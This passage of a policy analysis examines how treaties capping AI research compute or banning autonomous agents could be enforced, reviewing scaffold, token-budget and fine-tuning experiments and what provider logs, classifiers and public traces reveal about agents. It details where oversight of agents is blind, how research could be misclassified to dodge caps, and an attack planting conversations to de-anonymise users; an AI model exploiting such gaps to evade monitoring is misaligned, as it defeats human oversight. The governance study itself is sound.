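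Larsen and Dean (2026) use a 15% cap as their example on the AI Futures Project's blog. They roughly estimate that the cap, if it began in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion here means a period in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

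### Why a cap by purpose depends on content

Suppose two teams at a company each use 1,000 chips for a week. One is testing whether a new training method makes a model better at programming, and the other is testing whether the same method makes it less likely to lie. The chips perform the same kinds of operations and draw similar power, and most of the code may be identical. A cap on total compute treats both experiments alike, so an inspector only needs to know how much computation each one used. A cap on capabilities research may count the first and exempt the second, so somebody has to read the code or ask the teams what their experiments are for.

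In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they "seem fairly easy to game". It is harder to measure what compute is used for than how much is used. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about companies misclassifying capabilities research or moving it to compute outside the company, and note that both can happen without deliberate deception.

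The audit also covers customers' data, because a company might run its own research through what looks like a customer account, or have another company's public model do the work. Lifland therefore thinks auditors must be able to verify that models serving customers are not doing AI research that the company then uses internally. Account records may raise suspicion, but auditors would have to see the content of a long programming session to tell whether it was improving an online shop or a training algorithm. The exception for zero data retention protects some customers' privacy, but it might also let a company hide such research.

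Switching to a different pacing rule would not avoid the problem. Delaying the use of new models for capabilities research, for example, also requires auditors to know which model did which work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps on capabilities research as about as good as such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

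Lifland and colleagues suggest a way to reduce these judgements. If a company must publish the work it does with its safety allocation, auditors mostly have to check that it has published the work, not whether the work counts as safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for the work alone but have to share the results with its competitors. But companies may keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. Lifland and colleagues would therefore let companies keep some code secret but give auditors full access to the records of the work.

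Enforcing cruder rules takes less information about what data centres are running. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. An inspector can confirm that a building is switched off without knowing what its computers were used for. But a shutdown also deprives customers of the services, which the more detailed proposals are designed to avoid.

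### How many people the audits would affect

Supporters of compute caps can reply that even the most detailed of these audits would involve only a few companies. Lifland and colleagues assume three leading companies in one calculation. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares on-site inspectors who question AI companies' employees to the inspectors at banks and nuclear power plants. The companies' staff would lose some privacy at work, but nobody would search private homes or computers.

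This is a good reply to the charge that a cap and an agent ban would end up equally intrusive, but it is incomplete, because the logs also contain the conversations of customers, who may number in the hundreds of millions. Even so, auditors of a compute cap would be checking whether the company had broken a rule, and a customer's conversation would matter only as evidence of that. Under an agent ban that applied to everyone, the customer could be the offender, so the authority would have a reason to search each person's records for violations. Auditors of a compute cap could also work from samples, or have software look only for signs of AI research, and never learn the customers' names.

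The reply also depends on there being few companies to audit. A slowdown confined to the United States might end before the number grew, since Lifland and colleagues think China could catch up within a year or so. But Scher and colleagues want a treaty that could last for decades. If the compute needed to match a given model fell to a third each year, a developer with a ninth of the compute of today's leading companies could match their present models within two years. Unless the research restrictions worked, the treaty would then have to bring more companies under close inspection, and eventually the owners of small clusters.

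## Experiments on making a fixed model more autonomous

The claim that an agent ban needs closer monitoring than a compute cap depends on people being able to make an AI system more autonomous without a large training run. If autonomy came only from larger training runs, a cap would limit it too, and inspectors would have less reason to look at software, settings or transcripts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) argued that cheap changes to a finished model can make it considerably more capable. Experiments on agents have since given a better idea of how much difference such changes make.

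Most of these experiments measure how much an agent can finish on its own, not how much its user lets it do alone. Governments would mainly worry about agents that have both the ability and the permission to act alone.

### One agent at five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues show how permission can vary by describing the same agent at each of their five levels. Its model can operate ordinary computer programs, and its tools let it browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer. At every level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

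1. **User as operator.** The user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search queries when she opens a browser, summarises reports when she clicks a button and completes lines of code in her editor.
2. **User as collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits, and they divide the work. She might leave the reading to the agent and analyse the data herself. She can take over any of its tasks.
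3. **User as consultant.** The agent does the planning and the work, but asks her which literature to explore further and whether its sources are reliable. She can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to take over.
4. **User as approver.** Before the agent starts, she chooses which actions need her approval. It then interrupts her only when it is stuck or needs a decision, for example to ask for a password or to confirm the format of the report.
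5. **User as observer.** The agent produces the report alone. She can read a log of its activity and switch it off, but cannot give it further instructions.

The model, the tools and the computer stay the same throughout. Some steps up the scale would require new code, such as a screen where the user can edit the plan. The step from approver to observer might take little more than changing the settings so that no actions need approval. A user can also come close to the fifth level without changing anything, by approving every request without reading it. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" as an open problem, and point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to earn money is about as risky as one that needs none.

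Feng and colleagues outline what the five agents would do but do not build them or measure how often each one succeeds or causes harm. The example shows that autonomy can be a design choice, but not how much a given model could do with that autonomy.

### Certifying an agent's level

Feng and colleagues suggest autonomy certificates that would state the highest of these levels at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, a developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The body would then run its own private tests.

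One possible test starts by giving the agent a set of tasks and no help. If it succeeds often enough, it belongs at the fifth level. If not, a person or another AI system begins to help, first by answering requests for approval and then by giving advice, until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

Certificates would suit a ban that applies to developers, because such a ban relies on product tests. Other agents could read the certificates too, so an online shop's agent might refuse to deal with an uncertified agent, and no authority would have to watch the transaction. But a certificate covers only the configuration that the certifying body tested. A developer who adds a tool has to renew the certificate, and a user who connects the agent to her bank account also changes the configuration, probably without telling anyone.

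The test also partly measures competence. An incompetent agent that never asks for help would fail the first round and receive a lower level, even though its owner could still run it unattended. Putting a better model into the same software could raise the level without changing what the agent is allowed to do.

### Putting a new scaffold around the same model

A scaffold is code, so replacing it doesn't change the model's weights. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares agents on public tests. One of these, CORE-Bench, asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers by installing and running the papers' software. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the leaderboard team's own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, a scaffold made by Anthropic. After the team corrected some grading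 errors, the Claude Code score rose to 95%. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows that the Claude Code run also cost about half as much.

Claude Code raised Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, but lowered the older Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. The team was unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that the detailed instructions in the team's scaffold helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

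*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a more controlled comparison of five models and three scaffolds on 139 general tasks, such as browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. Another had the model write a full plan first, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, all played by the same model. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simple loop and 84% with the three-role scaffold.

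That 28-point gap overstates what the extra structure achieved. It excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and if these count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Starace had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so a scaffold that made them plan may have replaced planning they would normally do themselves. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gap on the same tasks was only 6 points.

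Two other comparisons found almost no effect on success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points, and most of the differences could have been chance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared elaborate commercial scaffolds with METR's own general-purpose ones by time horizon, the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, about the same as chance. OpenAI's Codex did no better for GPT-5.

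The large gaps probably come from comparisons in which one scaffold suits the task badly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites gaps of 34 to 48 points on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard between SWE-Agent, which is made for software engineering, and a general-purpose scaffold. It adds that public scores do not show which part of a scaffold makes the difference. Missing tools are one candidate, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that adding them often improves results by more than 10%. Once a scaffold has suitable tools, further refinement seems to add much less.

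This does not make an agent ban easier to enforce. If a simple loop works about as well as a polished commercial product, an authority gains little by controlling the product, because people can write the loop themselves. The comparisons also leave out the largest effect, which is having any scaffold at all, since a model alone could not attempt most of these tasks.

Scaffolds can also change how an agent behaves without changing how often it succeeds. In Vats and Golev's experiment, models using the scaffold Goose tended to stop when stuck. With OpenHands, the same models tended to continue until they ran out of turns or submitted a plausible but wrong solution. Persistence past obstacles is one of the three properties that Boddy and Joseph would limit by law. If persistence depends partly on the scaffold, a regulator who tests the model alone could miss it.

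A better score does not always mean more autonomy, either. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o apparently did better on a set of programming tasks when the software left it less to decide. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that the model solved 23.2% of the tasks with SWE-Agent and 38.8% with Agentless, a scaffold that *Mingbird* (2026), a paper about scaffolds for small models, describes as deliberately narrow.

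### Letting an agent compute for longer

Scaffolds usually stop an agent after it has used a certain number of tokens. Whoever runs the agent can raise that limit by changing one setting and paying for the extra inference. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six models in the same simple scaffold, with far more tokens than testers commonly allow and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. When the record of a task grew too long, the model replaced earlier parts of it with a summary.

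| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

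The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. In half of the runs, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was correct, which a real user often could not do. Without this help, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 8.3 points.

The gains in software engineering are small because testers already allow agents a lot of computation there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software tests by about 25%. Results on the medical test barely improved, probably because an agent can run a program to see whether it works but cannot check medical advice in the same way.

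The effect on long tasks matters most for autonomy, because an agent that can work for longer needs its user less often. AISI estimated the longest hacking task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that an agent could complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. In a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens.

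But more computation does not help indefinitely. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the limit added about the same number of points to the success rate, so each further point required a larger increase in the limit than the last. METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens and found that its time horizon barely changed.

Even the larger limit is tiny compared with a training run. If the model has 30 billion active parameters, as in the earlier example, 50 million tokens take

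6 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The draft treaty's ban on training begins at about 330,000 times that amount. One H100 at the working speed assumed earlier would finish the smaller amount in about two hours, though generating text is usually slower. The models AISI tested may be much larger than the one assumed here, but the conclusion would be the same for a model ten times the size.

### Training an existing model a little further

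Fine-tuning changes the weights, so unlike the other routes it is a form of training. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, on only 239 examples. The researchers built these from long chains of related changes to real software projects, and each averaged 85,000 tokens and 116 tool uses. The model's score on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks that need many tools, rose from 15.7% to 23.1%. Its average over six tests rose less, from 44.1% to 47.5%.

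The amount of computation can be estimated from the number of tokens. The examples contain about 20 million tokens in total (239 × 85,000), and training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. For a model with 30 billion active parameters, one pass through the examples takes

3 × 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

If developers had originally trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, one pass over the examples would take about 0.0002% of the original computation. Ten passes would still be far below the 1% that Heim and Koessler consider typical of fine-tuning. Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that are already public, about 27,000 times as much as one pass. Producing the examples took additional computation, because GLM-4.6 had to attempt the tasks and the researchers discarded its poor attempts, but this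 was inference, which a cap on training would not count.

The hardware needed is a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation. Chips that train a large model must hold extra data for updating the weights, so a cluster that can run the model may be too small to fine-tune it in full. Poorly chosen examples can also make a model worse. Training GLM-4.6 on another collection of 66,000 examples lowered its average score to 37.3%.

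*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) made up for a small model's short memory by fine-tuning it to manage its own record of a task in a very basic scaffold. On tests involving very long texts, the model then matched a frontier model that could read a million tokens at once, though the paper does not claim that the skill carries over to all tasks. The training examples came from much larger models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. A developer can therefore make a small model more autonomous cheaply, but in this case only because someone else had already paid for large training runs.

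### Why large-scale training still sets the limit

These methods work best on models that are already capable. Fine-tuning on the 239 examples raised the score of the smaller open-weight model Qwen3-32B on Toolathlon from 1.9% to 3.7%, still far below GLM-4.6's score before any fine-tuning. *AgenticQwen* (2026) trained small models to use tools well, but found that they still struggled with open-ended tasks and very long records. On the CORE-Bench leaderboard, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored either 9% or 11%, a difference of one task, in every configuration listed.

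The same pattern holds for extra computation. In McFadyen and colleagues' data on the 20-hour simulated attack, the oldest of five models stopped making progress before reaching the limit, apparently because it was not capable enough. Newer models made better use of large compute budgets, and on every test they solved tasks that older ones could not.

Better models make a large difference even when the scaffold stays the same. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that agents using a version of SWE-Agent solved 49.0% of programming tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4. No scaffold in the survey brought GPT-4o above 38.8%. Developers increasingly train their models for this kind of work, so some of the gains that outsiders attribute to a scaffold may come from the weights. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that developers' training can even make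 a model work less well in open-source scaffolds.

A company that can train a model to suit its own scaffold may also be able to train it to work badly in scaffolds that remove the user. That might give the company some control over what others do with the model, which would help enforce a ban that applies to developers. These experiments did not test this, and anyone with the weights could try to reverse the training by fine-tuning.

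The CORE-Bench results suggest that the effect of a better model depends on the scaffold, and vice versa. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code added 36 points, and so did moving Opus 4.5 from the team's old scaffold to Claude Code. In the old scaffold, Opus 4.5 had scored lower than Opus 4.1. Training had made Opus 4.5 capable of much more, but this became visible only after someone changed the scaffold.

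Training scale explains only part of the improvement between models. A new model may be larger, learn from better data and get more practice with tools, and comparisons between commercial models cannot separate these causes. Some of the improvement might therefore continue under a cap on training compute if developers used their allowed compute for practice with tools.

### What a training threshold leaves out

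Critics object that compute thresholds classify a model before others have finished improving it. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds a threshold, and this presumption does not change when a customer writes a better scaffold or pays for more tokens. Two models with the same training compute may therefore become agents of very different ability.

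A government could respond by leaving a safety margin. Suppose that it considers a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP dangerous without any later improvement. To allow for a 20-fold gain, the highest estimate that Heim and Koessler cite, it would have to set the cap at

10²⁵ ÷ 20 = 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

To keep this margin, the authority has to look for much smaller training runs, which can be done on small clusters that are difficult to find.

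It is also hard to know how large the margin should be. AISI found that progress in hacking over the past year looked about 60% faster when it gave models 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. So a margin based on older models, or on tests with a small token limit, would probably be too small. But the gains from extra tokens shrink relative to their cost, and the best scaffolds do little better than simple ones. The margin can be wrong by a large factor and still keep out models trained on a vastly greater scale.

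A cap on training compute would therefore limit how capable future agents become, even if the exact limit were unknown. It would not stop anyone from running an existing model as an agent, or from improving that agent with the methods described here until they yielded no further gains.

### What an inspector would have to look at

An agent ban would have to cover every route to more autonomy, and each leaves different evidence.

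| Change | What it alters | Who can make it | What an inspector would have to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing requests for approval | Settings | The user or the company deploying the agent | The agent's settings or its actions |
| Approving everything unread | The user's habits | The user | How the user reads and responds |
| Writing a new scaffold | Code | Anyone with access to a model | Code, often on a private computer |
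| Raising the token limit | A setting | Anyone who can pay for the inference | The volume of requests, if a provider runs the model |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Anyone with the weights and enough chips, or a provider's customer where the provider offers it | That training took place, and on what data |

Raising the token limit is the easiest change to monitor without reading content, because providers already count tokens to bill customers. Long tasks need the most tokens, so a limit per account would affect long unsupervised work first. It would also affect large jobs that involve little autonomy, such as translating a library's archive.

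Volume is a poor guide to what an agent is doing, however. In Vats and Golev's experiment, the scaffold that used the fewest tokens needed about 30,000 for each task solved, while the one that used the most needed about 40 times as many for a similar success rate. The same token count could therefore reflect one solved task or dozens. The remaining routes all involve settings, code, training data or the user's own behaviour, and monitoring these falls mostly on the top two steps of the intrusiveness scale.

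## What code, logs and public traces reveal about agents in use

Several groups have looked for evidence of autonomy in agents that people use. Their sources range from published software to customers' private conversations, so the studies give some idea of what an inspector could learn at each level of intrusion.

### Scoring autonomy from code

An inspector can read a scaffold's code without running the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They scored five attributes, each on a three-level scale. Two of these, actions and environment, determine how much impact an agent can have, and the other three concern oversight.

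| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Runs any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and compute | A protected container on the computer | The internet and the computer itself |
| Orchestration | A fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of rounds | No limit |
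| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Much of the scoring consists of finding particular settings. For example, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent waits for the user after every step, continues until someone tells it to stop, or never waits.

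Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight got the highest score for actions, and seven got the highest score for working without the user. The researchers' agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Developers write their own tools and combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes it harder to judge from the code what an agent can do. Ten applications are also too few to show how well the method would work on agents in general.

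Some of the ten are platforms on which users build agents and choose how autonomous to make them. Their code includes both settings that a ban would permit and settings it would forbid, so an inspector cannot tell from the code which ones a user chose. An application may also include one agent that consults the user and several that don't. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They leave the question open, but a law banning autonomy would have to answer it.

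Developers mostly kept the framework's default settings, except for Composio, which consistently let agents run code outside the protected container. An authority could therefore make many ordinary agents less autonomous by requiring safer defaults in a few popular frameworks, and it could check compliance just by reading public code. But anyone who wanted more autonomy could change the setting, and the authority would need to see that person's own copy of the code to find out.

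### What Anthropic could see of its customers' agents

A company that runs a model for others can observe agents at work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (the model's requests to use a tool) from the API, the service that connects other companies' software to Claude. It also used Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from beginning to end.

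Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, meaning how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users were giving existing models more freedom. After mid-January it fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks and the newcomers worked differently. An outside firm's telemetry shows a similar spread. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) puts the median Claude Code session at one minute and the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes, though it counts whole sessions instead of turns.

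Monitors can measure how long an agent works without seeing any content, but duration is a rough guide to autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous.

Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Under a law that required approval for every action, experienced users would be in violation more often than beginners, even if they were paying closer attention.

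Anthropic had Claude rate each tool call in a sample from its API after reading the instructions and conversation that led up to it. About 80% of calls seemed to come from agents with some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where their involvement might matter most.

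The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none. Suppose that it recognises all real human involvement and also sees a human in a fraction f of the calls that have none. The true share h then satisfies

0.73 = h + f(1 − h), so h = (0.73 − f) ÷ (1 − f).

If f were 10%, the true share would be 70%, and if f were 30%, it would be 61%.

A more serious limit is that Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions. Three hundred calls might come from one agent working through the night or from 300 people who each asked for one thing. Anthropic also cannot see what customers do with the results, so an agent that appears to act alone may be drafting payments that an employee checks before they go out. The company could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes many of the riskiest-looking actions were security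 tests.

These gaps can make agents look either less autonomous than they are, because unlinked requests hide long stretches of unsupervised work, or more autonomous, because some reviews go unseen. A ban that applies to providers would therefore require them to enforce a limit that their own records cannot measure.

### When approval stops being evidence

The approval figures went out of date within months. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in a mode where a classifier checks each action so the user doesn't have to. In October the company said it would extend this to most Claude apps.

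Before the change, users were approving 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably for harmless routine commands, so users were not necessarily being careless, but Anthropic suspects that many were approving requests by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written rules that automatically approved certain commands.

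An inspector who found a recorded approval would therefore have to determine whether it came from a classifier, a standing rule or a person, and whether that person had reviewed the action before approving it. But Anthropic announced that the product had become more autonomous by default, so an authority enforcing a ban on developers could have acted on the announcement without looking at any user's records.

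### What activity counts miss

A provider can count an agent's actions more easily than it can judge who is making the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines both in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The structure of the sessions shows that each user prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A model had to read the transcripts to determine who made the decisions. It estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

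The agent took about eight actions per prompt when the user kept control of how the work was done, and about 16 when the agent did most of the planning. But the number of actions also rose with the user's expertise, from about five per prompt for novices to 12 for experts. A user whose agent takes 12 actions per prompt may have handed over the planning or may just give good instructions. An authority could use such averages to follow a trend, but would learn little from them about any one person.

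The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which software starts the agent and nobody is there to send prompts. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. It is the kind of use an agent ban would most directly target.

### What a log would have to contain

Better logs might fill some of these gaps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares logging methods by ten criteria. Three concern whether a method logs a whole run, each call to a model or tool, or messages between agents and other systems. Two concern whether the agent's own software writes the log or something outside it intercepts the activity. The other five concern what the log records, and the Lisbon trip shows why each might matter.

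| Information | What it would show about the Lisbon booking |
|---|---|
| Execution context | Which agent acted, in which task, and how far the task had got |
| Inputs and results | The traveller's request, the flights found and the payment sent |
| Runtime metadata | When each step happened, how long it took and what it cost |
| Reasoning | The agent's stated plan and why it chose the morning flight |
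| Permissions | Whether the agent was allowed to pay without asking |

Wang and colleagues do not accept a log of identifiers, timestamps and status codes as a record of what an agent did unless it also keeps the inputs and results. Without them, a log might show that agent 12 called the payment tool at 9:14 and that the call succeeded, but the entry would be the same whether a traveller had compared three flights and chosen one herself or had been asleep.

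Most of the compared logging methods record operations well, but fewer record reasoning or permissions. Software can later reconstruct an agent's reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but an inspector who relied on that reconstruction would be accusing someone based on a plan the agent may never have had.

Of the five kinds of information, permissions bear most directly on autonomy, and they reveal relatively little about a person's life. A log designed for privacy could therefore record the type of each action, the permission in force and who or what approved it, and leave out the conversation. It would show that the traveller's agent could spend up to 300 euros without asking, but not where she was going. It would work less well for an agent that writes and runs its own code, since "ran a program" could describe almost anything. Its accuracy would also depend on the honesty of whoever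 controls the scaffold.

A log is harder to falsify when actions are recorded from outside the agent, for example where it contacts a payment service. But Wang and colleagues find that outside observers usually see less of the context, and that few methods combine the inside and outside views. Tasks that pass between several agents are even harder to follow. If a traveller's agent hands a booking to an airline's agent, the permission may be in one company's log and the payment in the other's. A common format would not be enough to join the two logs, because the companies may use the same field differently. For example, one might write "approved" only when a person has clicked to approve the action, while the other writes it whenever no rule blocked the action.

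### Analysis without human readers

Anthropic's researchers did not read the transcripts behind their figures. They used a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, first described, and which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, leaving out details that identify people.
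2. Software groups similar answers together.
3. It drops any group that contains too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model describes each remaining group in a few sentences. Researchers see the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group.

In spring 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's staff ran the analyses, and the outside researchers never saw the conversations. A regulator could use a similar arrangement to study how often agents act without approval.

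But the answers would be hard to check. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are difficult to catch when nobody can read the originals. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that a model required to judge every conversation will do so even when there is little evidence. The company withheld one set of results from the Oxford team because it suspected that a faulty prompt had produced misleading descriptions. A regulator who asked how autonomous the agent was in each conversation would get a rating for every one, even where the conversation didn't contain the answer.

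The pilot also left out API, Team and Enterprise customers. Using business data raises further confidentiality questions, but any estimate without it would miss the agents companies build for themselves.

Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of the tool that an attacker who plants conversations can sometimes make the summaries reveal a particular person's medical history. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward.

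Anthropic's tool processes content that people do not see, as would the secured computers that Baker and colleagues propose for inspections. Those computers would report whether a particular operator had broken a rule, but Anthropic designed its tool not to do this. Anthropic says it never analyses the behaviour of a specific individual or customer when it uses the tool for research. The minimum group size, which protects ordinary users, would also hide a single person running a dangerous agent.

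### Traces that anyone can see

Some evidence of how agents are used is already public. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending money. Judging by downloads, the last group's share of use rose from 27% to 65%.

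This method can give early warning. In December 2024 it detected an unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own. Stein also tried it with the UK's financial authorities to track the spread of tools that let agents make transactions. An authority could use this method without seeing anyone's account or conversations.

But a download does not show that an agent ever used the tool. Stein had download figures for only 42,498 of the tools, and 90% of the downloads were for software development. The tools also don't show how independently an agent works, which Stein notes depends on how people configure it.

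Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, looked for public traces of AI systems operating outside human control. They identified 12 kinds of trace from the literature and 14 expert interviews. They rate conversations that users post online as feasible to collect and highly informative, and report that one observatory has documented hundreds of incidents this way. Such posts depend on a user noticing something odd and choosing to share it, so they cannot show how common these incidents are.

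Bollinger and colleagues are most hopeful about network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models. An agent that uses such a model has to contact one of these companies at every step. They rate this traffic as highly informative but only moderately feasible to monitor, and cloud and model providers are best placed to see it. Like the physical signals discussed earlier, it probably would not show whether a user had approved an action.

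The paper rates activity at an inhuman pace, such as days of uninterrupted programming, as weak evidence of an agent because it is easy to imitate. Many of the most informative traces are private records, such as a provider's logs, and an agent running entirely on its owner's computer leaves much less for outsiders to see. Nobody has yet tested the paper's framework on a confirmed case of lost control.

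### Agents that carry their user's identity

If every agent had to identify itself, an authority would not need to guess which activity came from agents. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) describe such an arrangement in *Pegasus AI Studio*, on computers that many scientists share. A researcher logs in through her university, and the system gives her session a credential tied to her name. Any job her agent submits carries that credential, and the agent can do only what she is allowed to do. The system records how much each researcher uses the models, but stores the content only with consent. It can also require the user's approval before an agent changes anything.

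The facility can refuse any job without a valid credential because it controls the computers. This arrangement worked as intended in case studies, though the users had no reason to evade it. Elsewhere, an agent could often log in to a website with its user's password and pass for a person. The draft AI AGENT Act would link agents to their operators, which might help with agents from companies that comply.

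An identifier would make it easier to trace a suspected violation to the person responsible, but no easier to recognise a violation, because it does not show whether that person was watching.

### From an estimate to an accusation

A government that wanted to know how common highly autonomous agents are could learn a good deal from these sources without any official reading a private conversation. Sampling would not be the difficulty. If about a quarter of sessions ran without approval, a random sample of 10,000 would give a margin of error of

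1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

The classifier's mistakes would matter more, but people could measure them by checking a few hundred sessions with the users' consent, then correct the total as in the calculation for Anthropic's 73%. The corrected total would cover only use that passes through a cooperating provider, and for API customers it would also remain uncertain until providers could link requests into sessions.

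Errors that average out across many users can still lead to a false accusation against one of them. A provider might have 100,000 customers, of whom 1% run forbidden agents. If a screening program based on timing, volume and tool use caught 90% of the offenders and wrongly flagged 3% of everyone else, it would flag 900 offenders and 2,970 innocent customers. More than three-quarters of those flagged would be innocent. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to see the order of events in each session, the permissions in force and who approved what. Much of this information is in transcripts or on the customer's own computers.

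Even so, the inspector would examine 3,870 customers rather than 100,000. If screening can be made about this accurate, an agent ban would not require someone to read everybody's conversations with models that run on a provider's servers. Anthropic's difficulty with API traffic is a reason to doubt that screening can be this accurate at present.

Complete transcripts might not settle a case either. A company could claim that an employee had checked every payment before it was sent, and nothing in the provider's records would contradict it. An inspector would have to examine the company's own systems and question the employee to find out whether she had read the payments or just clicked to approve them.

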